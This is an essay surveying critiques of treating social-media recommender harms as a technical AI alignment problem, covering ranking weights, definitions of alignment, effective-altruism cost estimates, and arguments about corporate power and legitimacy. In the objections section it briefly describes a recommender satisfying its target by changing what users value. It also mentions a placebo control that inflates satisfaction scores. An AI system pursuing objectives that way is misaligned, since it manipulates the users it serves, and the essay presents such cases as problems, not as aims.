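# Critiques of treating recommender harms as a technical alignment problem

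## What does it mean to call recommender harms an alignment problem?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a very large set and ranks them for each user. Examples include social media feeds, YouTube's homepage and Netflix's film suggestions. Large platforms have mostly built these systems to increase engagement, meaning measurable user behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Critics have blamed the systems for political polarisation, compulsive use, the spread of false news and damage to mental health, but researchers still dispute how much the systems contribute to these problems.

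Since about 2019, some researchers have described recommender harms as an AI alignment problem. AI alignment is a research field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and many of its members worry most about future systems far more capable than any person. The alignment framing of recommender harms is roughly that a company would like to show people what they value but cannot measure value directly, so its engineers optimise a proxy objective, a measurable quantity such as clicks that stands in for value. Clicks go up, but users may not be better off. On this view, better design should close the gap. Critics object to this framing both from AI ethics, a field that studies the social effects of AI and who holds power over it, and from inside AI safety.

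### How a feed ranks posts

X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, and the accompanying documentation lists the steps. When a user opens the app, software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some that a model retrieves from the rest of the site. It drops duplicates, old posts and posts from accounts the user has blocked. A neural network then looks at the user's past behaviour and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular person will like it, reply to it, repost it, watch the video, block the author, report it, and so on. The next step multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

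score = Σ weight × P(action)

Each post's score is a weighted sum in which likes and reposts have positive weights and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After a few corrections, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author, the software ranks the posts and keeps those with the highest scores. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) simulates the feed with the same sum, applied to the predicted probabilities of a reply, a retweet, a like and a quote.

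The weights in a ranking formula can promote quarrelsome posts even if nobody at the platform prefers them. Suppose a platform scores posts by P(like) + 15 × P(comment). A user has a 5% chance of liking a quarrelsome post and a 4% chance of commenting on it, so it scores 0.65. The same user has a 20% chance of liking a useful post and a 1% chance of commenting on it, so it scores 0.35. The quarrelsome post ranks higher because comments are weighted so heavily, even though the user is four times as likely to like the useful one.

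Now suppose the platform also predicts how likely the user is to call each post worth their time, and adds 2 × P(worth their time) to the score. If that probability is 0.2 for the quarrel and 0.7 for the useful post, the useful post now ranks above the quarrel.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score on engagement | P(worth their time) | Score with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrelsome | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
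| Useful | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.75 |

This is a solution in a sense, but the example leaves open how to predict that answer and who chooses the weight 2.

Survey answers are hard to predict because users click far more often than they fill in surveys. Errors in these predictions can undo the correction to the ranking. If the model predicts 0.4 and 0.5 when the true values are 0.2 and 0.7, the quarrel again ranks first, by 1.45 to 1.35. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) treats the problem as a balance between how faithfully each behaviour a platform might predict reflects what users value and how noisy the prediction is. Weights that ignore the noise may give a worse overall estimate of value, even when they track the right behaviours.

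Asking users about single posts may also not be the right approach. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) could easily tell content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed should put first, which is encouraging for efforts to ask users what they value. But they reasoned about the feed as a whole, weighing the balance and variety of viewpoints in it. A term that scores each post separately cannot account for that balance and variety.

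In this example, the useful post ranks above the quarrel only if the weight is greater than 0.6. Data on likes and comments cannot determine the right weight, so somebody has to decide how much a user's considered opinion should count relative to a comment.

Real platforms make such decisions all the time. In August 2026 X added its working weights to the public code, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* on a Russian technology site. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of that code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. The same post explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, and that large weights are partly due to the actions being rare. Some of the choices still look like policy. When two users follow each other, X raises the weight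 on a reply to an original post from 5 to 20, which favours conversation between acquaintances. A reply therefore weighs 10 or 40 times as much as a like, and the invented ratio of 15 falls between the two.

Those ratios have changed a lot. When Twitter first published ranking code in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that platforms change their weights frequently, and Twitter had already revised its file once by the time the institute wrote. Some of the drop from 54 to 10 may reflect a new prediction model, but somebody at the company set both numbers.

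### Two senses of alignment

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) gave the fullest early statement of the alignment framing in *What are you optimizing for?*. They began from the general problem of making an AI system's behaviour fit the values of its principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. They defined recommender alignment as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. These goals sometimes conflict, and they identified choosing the stakeholders and settling their competing demands as the central challenge of involving them.

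Much of the paper describes what companies were already doing. Stray and colleagues found a common pattern of three steps, which they called identification, operationalization and adjustment. Clickbait is their clearest case. Early recommenders showed people the items they were most likely to click on, which rewarded catchy titles regardless of content. Designers noticed the problem and named it (identification). They then needed a way to detect it (operationalization). Yahoo and Facebook used "dwell time", the time a reader spends on a page before coming back, and later most large platforms trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled by hand. Finally, the designers changed the system so that less clickbait got through (adjustment). They could add an objective during training, prefer product changes that reduced clickbait when deciding what to launch, or move individual items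 down the ranking when serving them. The "worth their time" term in the two-post example would go through the same three steps, with survey answers as the labels.

The paper criticises this practice as reactive, because it takes up problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread. Fixing one problem can also cause another. A platform that switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for time in the app may get less clickbait and more addiction. And because somebody at the company has to notice a problem before anyone works on it, the process favours problems that affect designers and their social circles, as well as the designers' own moral views. Facebook changed several of its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to take account of "meaningful social interactions", an explicit proxy for well-being, but by the time of the paper nobody had published information on whether well-being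 improved. The paper proposes better measures of alignment, user participation in design, systems that learn values through interaction, and more weight on judgements that people make after reflection. It also discloses that earlier versions left out the names of two of its five authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, because of a decision by their employer.

Several projects have since tried to specify which values a recommender should serve. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) merged earlier lists of values, including one from a large BBC study of its users. They refined the result through a survey and workshop with about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association of companies, universities and civil society groups. They treated alignment as one of several frames, alongside fairness, well-being, human rights and the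 enforcement of platform rules. They also explained that a list of harms is not enough, because a platform that stops optimising for engagement must optimise for something else, which somebody has to specify. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the values each post expresses, and software that ranks the feed by weights that users set or the software infers. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) still use the vocabulary of alignment in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*.

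Many AI safety researchers use "alignment" much more narrowly. Paul Christiano gave the standard formulation in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), where an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. He explicitly excluded the problem of figuring out which thing is right. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment either. An assistant who buys apples for H, wrongly believing that H likes them, is aligned in this sense because the assistant was trying to please H.

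Stray and colleagues' definition includes the goals of users and society, so a feed that maximises engagement exactly as its owner intends is misaligned if users regret the hours they spend on it or if public debate suffers. Under Christiano's definition, the same feed is aligned if H is the company, because the company wants engagement and the system supplies it, but misaligned if H is the user.

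The test applies Christiano's wording somewhat loosely. A formula that adds up weighted probabilities hardly "tries" to do anything, and Christiano warned that alignment becomes hard to talk about for systems of very low capability. He also thought it a mistake to infer a system's motives from the objective that engineers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but humans want many other things. A stricter reader might therefore say that the narrow sense does not apply to feeds at all, which is different from calling them misaligned and gives the alignment framing no more support.

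The difference between the definitions matters because the phrase "misaligned recommender" covers two different situations. With clickbait, designers optimised for clicks and got something they did not want, so they need better techniques. With the quarrelsome feed, the company may be content because people comment, stay and see advertisements. Better techniques would let that company change the feed but would not make it want to. How far the alignment framing explains the harms of real feeds depends largely on how many of those feeds resemble the clickbait case, and answering that requires looking at companies at least as much as at algorithms.

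### The case for recommender alignment as a cause

In 2019, two years before their paper with Stray, Vendrov and Nixon argued for this kind of work in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. Their audience this time was the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. They proposed that recommender alignment was among the best "cause areas", the movement's term for problems such as global health or AI risk.

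They used "aligned" to mean closer to users' values, and above all to what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. In one of their examples, a feed sends users a monthly summary of how they divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, lets them set the division they would prefer, and steers towards it. In another, a user tells the system in ordinary language that they want to get fit or see more of their friends, and it adjusts its suggestions to match.

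Vendrov and Nixon thought the strongest argument for aligning recommenders, beyond better feeds, was that the work would help align more capable AI. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. Intelligence agencies trying to sway elections and firms gaming search results already attack recommenders, so making an aligned recommender withstand them would teach researchers things about robustness that an internal test team could not. Recommenders also get human feedback of every quality from billions of users, whereas alignment researchers at the time often tested ideas in toy simulations. An aligned recommender, like an aligned AGI, would have to learn preferences from language, explain its choices and ask people what they meant. Because recommenders are so widely deployed, bad alignment ideas would fail quickly and in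 public. Casper similarly argued in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* (2022) that making recommenders go well would require real progress on inferring what people truly want rather than what they seem to want.

Vendrov and Nixon conceded that the work might also do damage. If the AI systems that people use most became helpful and transparent, the public might lose its healthy suspicion of AI and hand over more decisions, and the techniques that worked on those systems might then fail on more capable ones. A company could also use techniques for reducing anger in a feed to increase it, and information about a person's long-term goals could help make a system more addictive. Partial success worried them too, because a feed that reduces anger would reduce anger at a genocide, or at the government's failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina.

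Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on the big platforms, or about 100 million person-years every year, though they noted that recommenders do not drive all of that time. They guessed that an aligned system would make the time 1% better, which means that 1 million quality-adjusted life years are lost annually, each equal to a year of life in full health. The estimate depends on the 1% figure, which they said "seems conservative" but did not support with any measurement. They said the total could easily be wrong by two orders of magnitude in either direction, which gives a range from 10,000 to 100 million.

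Their estimate of the spillover to general AI alignment is even rougher. Given the technical overlap, they thought it plausible that solving recommender alignment would solve 1–10% of the general problem, though they could imagine worlds where the figure was 0.1% or 90%. They combined this with an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, that doubling the effort on AI alignment would reduce the risk from AI by about 1%, and concluded that work on recommenders would reduce it by 0.01–0.1%. On the organisation's logarithmic scale for ranking problems, the spillover scored between 23 and 26, compared with 20 for climate change and 27 for AI risk itself. Even on these favourable assumptions, a person who cared mainly about AI risk would do better to work on it directly. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made much the same point in the comments.

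Both authors qualified their analysis. Vendrov added a note saying that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". In their economic picture, aligned recommenders are inevitable because companies will rush to adopt them once somebody shows that they are practical and profitable, and a small research field of 10 to 30 people might bring that moment three years closer. The two put about 30% on the possibility that this whole picture was wrong in a way that would dramatically undermine the analysis. In 2021, after Shah had criticised their sources, they added a correction saying that the evidence that recommenders cause concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but that their main argument did not strongly depend on it.

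That last claim is more defensible than it may sound. The figure of a million life years measures how far existing feeds fall short of a better one that nobody has built, so it could be right even if existing feeds do no harm. For the same reason, it is neither evidence of harm nor an estimate of the damage social media does.

A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender raised a harder problem when they said they did not know what it would mean to measure its alignment. People surely prefer its suggestions to random ones, but few rate anything, and people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix served them the documentaries and more of them cancelled, it is unclear what that would reveal about their true preferences. Other commenters suggested surveys and experiments, which would help. But Vendrov and Nixon's case depends on knowing whether a feed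 has become 1% better, and nobody can tell that without an agreed measure.

### The objections

AI ethics scholars object that the alignment framing depoliticises recommender harms by presenting a conflict over interests and power as a neutral technical problem. Another objection is that companies know how to fix their feeds but lack the incentive. One reader told Vendrov and Nixon, "This is not a research problem", though Vendrov thought research was the bigger constraint. Shah doubted that anyone had shown recommenders to be a major problem. Some AI safety researchers think feeds differ too much from superhuman agents (hypothetical AI systems that plan towards goals more capably than people can) for work on one to teach much about the other. Sceptics of this transfer can also ask whether anything learned from feeds has improved chatbots and AI agents. If recommenders cause preference shift,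 meaning that what they show people changes what those people want, then "what users value" is not a fixed target, and a system could meet it by changing what users value. Some people who accept that feeds do harm would rather rely on regulation, lawsuits and user controls than wait for companies to adopt a better objective.

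## Does the alignment framing hide questions of power?

The claim that the alignment framing depoliticises recommender harms can mean at least three things. The first is that the framing gets the cause wrong, because a feed that maximises engagement is doing exactly what its owner wants. The second is that it protects companies, because engineers adjust the ranking while the ownership and business model stay the same. The third is that it leaves out legitimacy. On this view, a company that decides what billions of people see is governing them, and nobody gave it the right to, however good its feed is.

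A person can accept any one of these complaints and reject the others. For example, someone who believes Facebook sincerely dislikes clickbait can still think it has no right to decide what counts as clickbait for everyone else.

Most of the critics discussed here address a broader subject than recommender alignment. Some write about mathematical optimisation in general, and others about all software through which people interact. None of them focuses mainly on the recommender alignment papers, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to those papers.

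### Is anything misaligned?

Critics argue that a feed's harms come from the aims of the company that runs it rather than from a failure of engineering. The company is the feed's principal, and the feed produces the engagement the company wants. On this view, the feed is aligned in the narrow sense that it does what its principal wants.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues would reject that conclusion, because they defined alignment more broadly. But the critic can make the same point without the word "alignment", by arguing that the harms persist because the company prefers a feed that causes them. That could be true of some companies but not others.

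Companies' goals are also more complicated than maximising engagement. Stray and colleagues' 2022 synthesis notes that better content ranking often does not translate directly into revenue. Subscription services need to keep their subscribers, but current recommenders struggle to optimise for long-term outcomes. Advertising-funded services often use separate recommenders for posts and advertisements, with different objectives. Direct optimisation for profit is most advanced in online shopping. Several co-authors worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, so they were well placed to know this, but their employers also had an interest in what they concluded.

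If engagement is only a proxy for what the company wants, as it is for what users want, then a feed that keeps people scrolling this month but drives them to leave next year is misaligned even in the narrow sense. This weakens the critic's argument, but it does not help users much. Engineers who fixed the problem would have aligned the feed with long-run profit, and no ranking technique can determine how closely that profit tracks what users value.

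It is also possible to accept that feeds work as designed and call them misaligned anyway. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, does this. By "functional misalignment" she means a systematic mismatch between what engineers optimise these systems to do, which is to predict observable behaviour, and the human goals that the predictions should serve. She proposes three mechanisms:

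- Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained on behaviour learns mostly about the reactions.
- What the system shows people changes what they do, and their behaviour then becomes its next batch of training data.
- Across millions of users, these loops produce large effects that nobody chose, such as hostility between groups.

On this account more data and more accurate predictions would not help, and they might make things worse.

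One of Lerman's examples involves no profit motive. In the MusicLab experiment, published in 2006, participants listened to songs by unknown artists, which the researchers ranked by number of previous downloads. Songs that got ahead early became more visible, which put them further ahead. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones did varied widely between identical runs of the experiment, and a song's quality, as measured in a control group, was a poor predictor of its success. The researchers were academics with no advertisements to sell, so a ranking based on behaviour can go wrong even when its owner gains nothing from the result. The experiment is evidence against the view that the business model explains everything, though it is little evidence of how much harm social media does, because a lopsided song chart is very different from a divided electorate.

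Lerman describes the misalignment as "functional, not intended". That may be fair to how engagement ranking began, but it is generous to a company that has learned about a harm and kept the same objective.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, a paper about optimisation in general, distinguish careless omissions from deliberate ones. They imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth and therefore switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. If the person who set up the optimisation did not know about the conditions, leaving them out of the formula was careless, and if the person did know, it was deliberate. The formula is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which it was by reading it.

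X's published code shows which behaviours the company rewards through its ranking weights, but not what its managers knew when they chose those weights. The argument about causes therefore depends on evidence of what people inside the companies knew and did, which analysing the word "alignment" cannot provide.

### Does calling it a design problem protect companies?

Critics who think the framing protects companies point to the limits of what engineers can change. If a harm looks like an engineering problem, people leave it to engineers. The engineers who can change a feed work for the platform or need its data and permission. They can change the ranking, but not who owns the company or how it makes money. If the ownership and the business model most need to change, the problem is left to people who cannot solve it, and the company carries on in the meantime.

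The claim about the engineers' position is well supported. The 2021 paper drew its examples from projects that companies had run themselves, and an employer's decision kept two of its authors' names off the earlier versions. The 2022 synthesis explicitly aims for ideas that industry can apply. It discusses revenue under the heading of "usefulness", where Stray and colleagues write that all recommenders must be useful to their operator by some measure. This is true, since no company will run a recommender it has no use for. But it also means, much as the critics complain, that every proposal has to satisfy the operator, while the values of users and society are traded off against one another.

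The critics could also use a warning in the synthesis, which cites research suggesting that placebo controls, or settings that do nothing, can make users more satisfied. A platform that measured alignment by user-reported satisfaction could therefore improve its score by adding a slider that has no effect.

Laufer and colleagues formalise the claim that ownership matters however skilled the engineers are. They compare two ways for a city to provide public transport. Private firms maximise profit, subject to a contract that requires some service to poor neighbourhoods. A public agency maximises access, subject to a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money, but they can lead to very different levels of service, because a constraint rules out some options without giving the decision-maker a reason to prefer any of the rest. The chosen option therefore tends to be at the limit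 of what the constraint allows.

Suppose a platform can choose between three feeds. Feed A scores 100 on engagement and 10 on harm, feed B scores 90 and 6, and feed C scores 88 and 2. If the owner maximises engagement subject to a harm limit of 6, the platform will use B, even though C has two-thirds less harm and only 2 points less engagement. If the owner instead minimises harm while keeping engagement above 85, the platform will use C. The engineers, feeds and measurements are the same in both cases, but the owner has chosen a different goal as the objective.

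The weakest step in the argument is the claim that audiences will leave a problem to engineers if it looks technical. A survey experiment could test this, but without such evidence the claim is only plausible. There are also counterexamples. Lerman uses the vocabulary of misalignment throughout, yet still concludes by telling legislators, regulators and civil society groups that the task is to redesign the incentives that make misalignment "the path of least resistance" for platforms, though she does not say which incentives to change or how.

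Lerman also argues that some values require limits on optimisation itself. In her view, a platform cannot protect the diversity of what people see, or the stability of their preferences, by adding terms to an engagement objective, because both depend on the feedback between users and the system. This conclusion seems too strong, because her argument shows only that a formula which scores posts one at a time will miss diversity, not that every possible objective would. As the three feeds illustrate, a company that still wants engagement will also do the least that a limit allows. Her limits would therefore achieve much less without the change in incentives.

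Another counterexample comes from the recommender alignment literature. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, uses the 2021 definition of the problem, trains recommenders in a toy environment, and then examines competition between recommenders as a possible solution. A toy environment provides little evidence about real markets, and Carvalho describes the work as touching only superficially on many points. Still, the alignment framing led Carvalho to competition, which is a question about industry structure.

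Technical design and power are hard to separate. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) attributes part of platforms' power to the way recommenders learn. Existing systems use clicks, shares and time spent to infer what a post is about and who will like it. Only a company that connects many users to a lot of content can collect enough of this data. More users provide more data, which improves the recommendations and attracts more users. If engineers could build good recommenders that did not need such data, smaller organisations could run them. This would shift power in a way that changing how much a recommender weights replies would not.

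But building such a system would not get anyone to adopt it. Laufer and colleagues describe a precedent in finance, where firms were slow to adopt software for optimising investment portfolios. According to a study they quote, the most important reason was probably political, because using the software properly meant reorganising the firm, and managers did not want to hand decisions to quantitative analysts. A platform whose advantage comes from its data has an even clearer reason to ignore a method that makes the data less valuable.

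The alignment framing risks protecting a company when the people using it depend on that company's cooperation and plan only for changes it would welcome. This is true of much recommender alignment work, but not all of it.

### Who has the right to govern a feed?

Seth Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, develops the argument about legitimacy at length. The essay, based on a lecture he gave at Stanford, later appeared in a philosophy journal as *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025). He writes about recommenders as only one part of what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the software through which people deal with one another, including social media, search engines, online shops, chatbots and email.

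Lazar defines power, roughly, as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Political philosophers have mostly studied extrinsic power, which acts on relationships from outside. A law, for example, can forbid an act, but people can still do it and risk the penalty. Intermediary power acts from inside, because the relationship takes place through the intermediary. Meta's virtual world has a personal boundary that prevents one user's avatar from groping another's, so no rule against it is necessary. A feed has a milder form of this power, since a post ranked very low reaches almost nobody, even if its author is free to publish it.

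Matchmakers and brokers have always had intermediary power, and Lazar thinks laws and languages have a version of it too. He thinks platforms combine features of this power in a new way. They can shape relationships on the scale of a legal system, adapt to each person, and be changed by a single executive. His example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of polarising posts. Platform power is also easier to criticise than the power of an economic system or a language, because a particular person could use it differently.

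Applied to recommender alignment, his argument runs as follows:

1. A company that ranks what the public sees governs its users, because it settles, applies and enforces the norms by which they communicate.
2. Governing people is acceptable only for the right ends, by the right procedures, and by someone with the authority to do it.
3. This authority has to come from the people who are governed, through democratic procedures.
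4. Aligning a feed with human values improves the ends, but it does not supply the procedures or the authority.
5. The people who use the platforms have never authorised them in this way.

It follows that even a very well aligned feed would be a form of illegitimate rule.

Lazar makes this point about the alignment of chatbots. He thinks companies that align language models with human values address, at best, what their power is for, while they settle questions of safety unilaterally and without transparency. He also thinks the real target of this alignment is the user, because it stops people from doing certain things with the model.

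This applies well to feeds. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues ask whether a recommender that can infer that someone has an eating disorder should go against that person's stated wish to watch dieting videos. Many people would say yes, but a platform that does this has overruled the user, even if it was right to, and a list of values does not determine who may overrule whom.

One objection to the claim that platforms govern their users is that nobody has to use them. *Algorithms and the justification of power*, by MacInnes, reports Lazar's reply at a University of Toronto seminar. He said that platforms have become so essential to daily life that most people cannot reasonably avoid them, and that people who do stay away still live with any polarisation the platforms create.

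Both answers are more convincing for the largest social networks than for recommenders in general. A person can ignore Netflix's homepage without losing touch with friends or customers, so the argument covers only some of the systems that recommender alignment researchers write about. The second answer may also apply too broadly. Newspapers affect people who never read them, yet few people think editors need democratic authorisation. Lazar could reply that a newspaper does not carry its readers' conversations with one another or rearrange itself for each reader. These differences are real, although some are matters of degree.

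Another reply is that competition would give users some control, because they could leave a badly run platform for a better one. According to MacInnes, Lazar answered that the better companies would then in effect be subsidising the bad behaviour of the worse ones. This answer is not very convincing, because being able to leave normally does limit the power of an employer or a shop. The point about people who don't use the platforms is a stronger answer, since they can't leave a platform they never joined.

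The claim about authority is the most philosophical part of the argument and the easiest to reject. Lazar asks the reader to imagine a ruler who uses power for good ends but doesn't have to. The ruler's subjects are still at risk of bad treatment and have no way to make their disagreement with a decision count. That is a good argument for accountability, but Lazar wants more. He thinks the Facebook Oversight Board, which rules on the platform's moderation decisions, often decides reasonably and follows impeccable procedures but lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. A reader who cares mainly about results will think a board that decides well is good enough.

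It is also unclear how much democratic authorisation would require. It could mean only that a legislature licenses private platforms under published rules, as many countries do with broadcasters, or it could mean that users vote on the weights. Lazar says he offers only a very general framework. Licensing would disrupt companies far less than user voting.

Lazar argues that the people who are governed should have some part in making the rules, be able to see how those rules apply, get consistent treatment, hold their rulers to account and have some chance to resist. He points out that law provides a few of these things almost by accident. It depends on people choosing to obey, so it has to be public, which lets people criticise or defy it. A ranking formula works equally well when nobody knows what is in it. X has become more transparent by publishing its ranking weights, but its users still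 have no part in choosing them. Lerman reaches a similar view, since making a feed fully transparent doesn't stop it from maximising engagement.

Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees with Lazar that the design choices behind these systems are a kind of government, but thinks he exaggerates how new it is. Law also controls people by not giving them an option. Until 1974, she writes, women in the United States could not have credit in their own name, and no threat of punishment was needed because they were not eligible. People also get around content filters much as they get around police. During the protests in China in 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, and their supporters online posted long blocks of text repeating the characters for "good" and "yes".

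Her more important disagreement is about where to begin. Lazar first asks what gives the rulers the right to rule, while Jørgensen would first ask which options the governed need if they are to avoid oppression. One advantage of her approach is that it covers cases where no particular agent is in charge and the uncoordinated behaviour of many people leaves some groups exploited or powerless, as can happen with feeds. Lazar himself thinks that many, perhaps most, of the problems of online life come from other users, whom the platforms enable and encourage.

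Even a feed under perfect democratic control could bury a minority's posts because most people dislike them. MacInnes has a related worry that ordinary people use platforms to enforce conformity on individuals. So even with authorisation, somebody has to work out what a good feed would do, and recommender alignment researchers are trying to do that. The argument about legitimacy shows that their answer would be incomplete, but it does not show that their question is wrong.

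Lazar's second lecture, *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, deals with the platforms that host public debate. He compares fixing each problem as it appears to a game of Whac-A-Mole, and warns that platforms may cause new problems as fast as they fix old ones if their underlying goal is still profit. He therefore wants a positive ideal, partly because someone has to say what recommenders should optimise for if not engagement. Stray and colleagues gave the same reason in their 2022 synthesis for writing about values rather than harms.

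### Does the fault lie in the framing or in how people use it?

The 2021 paper is a poor example of depoliticisation, since it puts competing demands at the centre of the problem and admits that current practice favours designers' moral views. The 2022 synthesis counts non-users among a platform's stakeholders, and its policy discussion looks for gaps between what policymakers and technical researchers are doing.

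But both papers are weak on authority. In the synthesis, Stray and colleagues write that designers must consider or solicit stakeholders' opinions "in some way", and mention methods ranging from surveys to organised deliberation. A survey would satisfy that requirement even if the company then ignored the results. Lazar's complaint about the Oversight Board applies with more force here, because the board at least issues decisions.

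Better measurement cannot remove the conflict between stakeholders' goals. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (2022) uses the example of Facebook, whose many stakeholders include users, advertisers, content creators and moderators. A system that trades off their goals cannot be fully aligned with any of these groups.

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the usual justification for recommenders, that they satisfy people's preferences, lacks a coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related. If they are right, an engineer who picks a signal for "what users value" has taken a side in a dispute about welfare, even with a single user, and cannot present the choice as a measurement. Khosrowi and Beck propose an interdisciplinary research programme to fill this gap, but it would probably produce several defensible theories, and someone would still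 have to choose between them.

One part of the depoliticisation charge applies to the framing itself. An optimisation problem assumes a decision-maker with a fixed set of options, which Laufer and colleagues observe "avoids thorny questions about who is in control and whether they ought to be". A model of a regulatory fine, for instance, may treat the fine as a number someone chooses, although real fines result from long bureaucratic and deliberative processes. They also note that other scholars have described some applications of mechanism design, the study of how to design rules for markets and other systems of self-interested participants, as "technologies of depoliticization". Viljoen and co-authors make a related point in a 2021 passage that Lazar quotes, arguing that online marketplaces and similar platforms are not neutral intermediaries and that their designs and optimisation strategies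 channel power. Neither remark is about recommender alignment, but they describe a habit that researchers in that field could easily adopt, for example by writing that "we" should optimise feeds for well-being without saying who "we" are.

Leaving that question open is different from denying that it exists, and people who use the framing treat it in different ways. Vendrov and Nixon came closest to assuming there was no conflict in 2019, when they expected companies to rush to adopt aligned recommenders. If that were true, the interests of companies and users would converge without outside pressure, though Vendrov and Nixon had doubts about this themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues partly answered the question by letting users set the weights on their own feeds, though that gives no say to people affected by other users' feeds. Lerman says explicitly that choosing whose values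 these systems should serve is a normative decision. The depoliticisation therefore comes mostly from particular uses of the framing, above all those that assume the company will cooperate.

Some of the critiques are also incomplete. Lazar complains that much writing about technology treats naming power as enough to condemn it, without distinguishing permissible from impermissible power. He thinks some algorithmic power is morally necessary, because people will not give up platforms and somebody has to protect users from one another. Critics who accept this and reject engagement as a goal still have to say how a legitimate authority should rank posts.

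## Do companies lack the knowledge to fix their feeds, or the incentive?

Much of the argument about power depends on whether companies would run better feeds if they knew how to build them. In the discussion under his 2019 essay with Nixon, Vendrov thought a lack of research was holding recommender alignment back more than a lack of incentives. He believed most companies would start optimising for a robust, well-validated metric of user value if somebody gave them one, even if that meant less growth or revenue in the short term. As evidence, he cited Twitter's call for research on measuring the "health" of its conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news.

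Other commenters disagreed. One replied that the algorithms already did what their creators intended. Another suspected the biggest obstacle was principal–agent problems, which arise when someone acts on another person's behalf but has different interests. For example, a company may serve its users badly because doing so is profitable, and a manager may harm the company to earn a bonus tied to quarterly results.

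Someone else pointed out that Facebook already knew enough to offer a switch that turned off inflammatory political news. Vendrov answered that 99% of users would never touch it, so no engineer or product manager had a reason to build it. He was roughly right about the number. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users change their ranking settings. It also quotes an internal Meta document, made public by a lawsuit, about hiding like counts on posts. Only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The company's choice of default therefore matters much more than whether it offers a switch.

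Shah asked why altruistic outsiders should expect to do better than the people who already work at these companies. He saw an advantage for altruists only if the companies' incentives differed from what was good for people. This is a problem for Vendrov, because a company with bad incentives may ignore the outsiders' research, and a company with good ones has more data and money to do the research itself. Vendrov and Nixon answered that this research is partly a public good, which companies underfund because their rivals also benefit. They compared it to AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition that Google quickly built on without having invented or funded it. Their answer works only if a better feed is worth money to the company that adopts it.

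### When does a better feed pay for itself?

Suppose a platform funded by advertising has 1,000 users who each spend 30 minutes a day on it, and it earns $0.002 per minute (all these numbers are invented):

revenue = users × minutes per user × revenue per minute = 1,000 × 30 × $0.002 = $60 a day

Its engineers then find a way to rank posts that users value more. Minutes per user fall by 3% because people waste less time, but the platform has 1% more users because fewer people quit. Daily revenue is now 1,010 users × 29.1 minutes × $0.002 per minute = $58.78. The better feed costs the company $1.22 a day, and further proof that users value it would not change that. If minutes per user fall by a fraction *m*, the number of users has to rise by *m*/(1 − *m*) to make up for it, which is about 3.1% here. With only 1% more users, advertisers would have to pay about 2.1% more per minute for the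 company to break even.

The company may also lose minutes immediately and gain users slowly. Suppose minutes fall by 3%, but the better feed increases the number of users by 0.5% every month. Revenue passes its old level in the seventh month, and the company has recovered the lost revenue by the end of the twelfth. A two-week test would show the loss but little of the growth in users.

Cunningham and colleagues write that a company typically decides whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks of testing, and often judges its teams on results over six to twelve months. A company could therefore reject a feed because of an early loss, even if the feed would have made it money over a longer period. Rejecting the feed is weak evidence of bad incentives unless the company had good reason to think the loss would last.

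### Better signals that companies adopted

Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a one-day workshop about signals other than engagement, such as ratings of a post's quality and users' answers to surveys. Most of the 18 participants were from large platforms. The paper describes several cases in which using these signals reduced engagement at first but brought benefits later.

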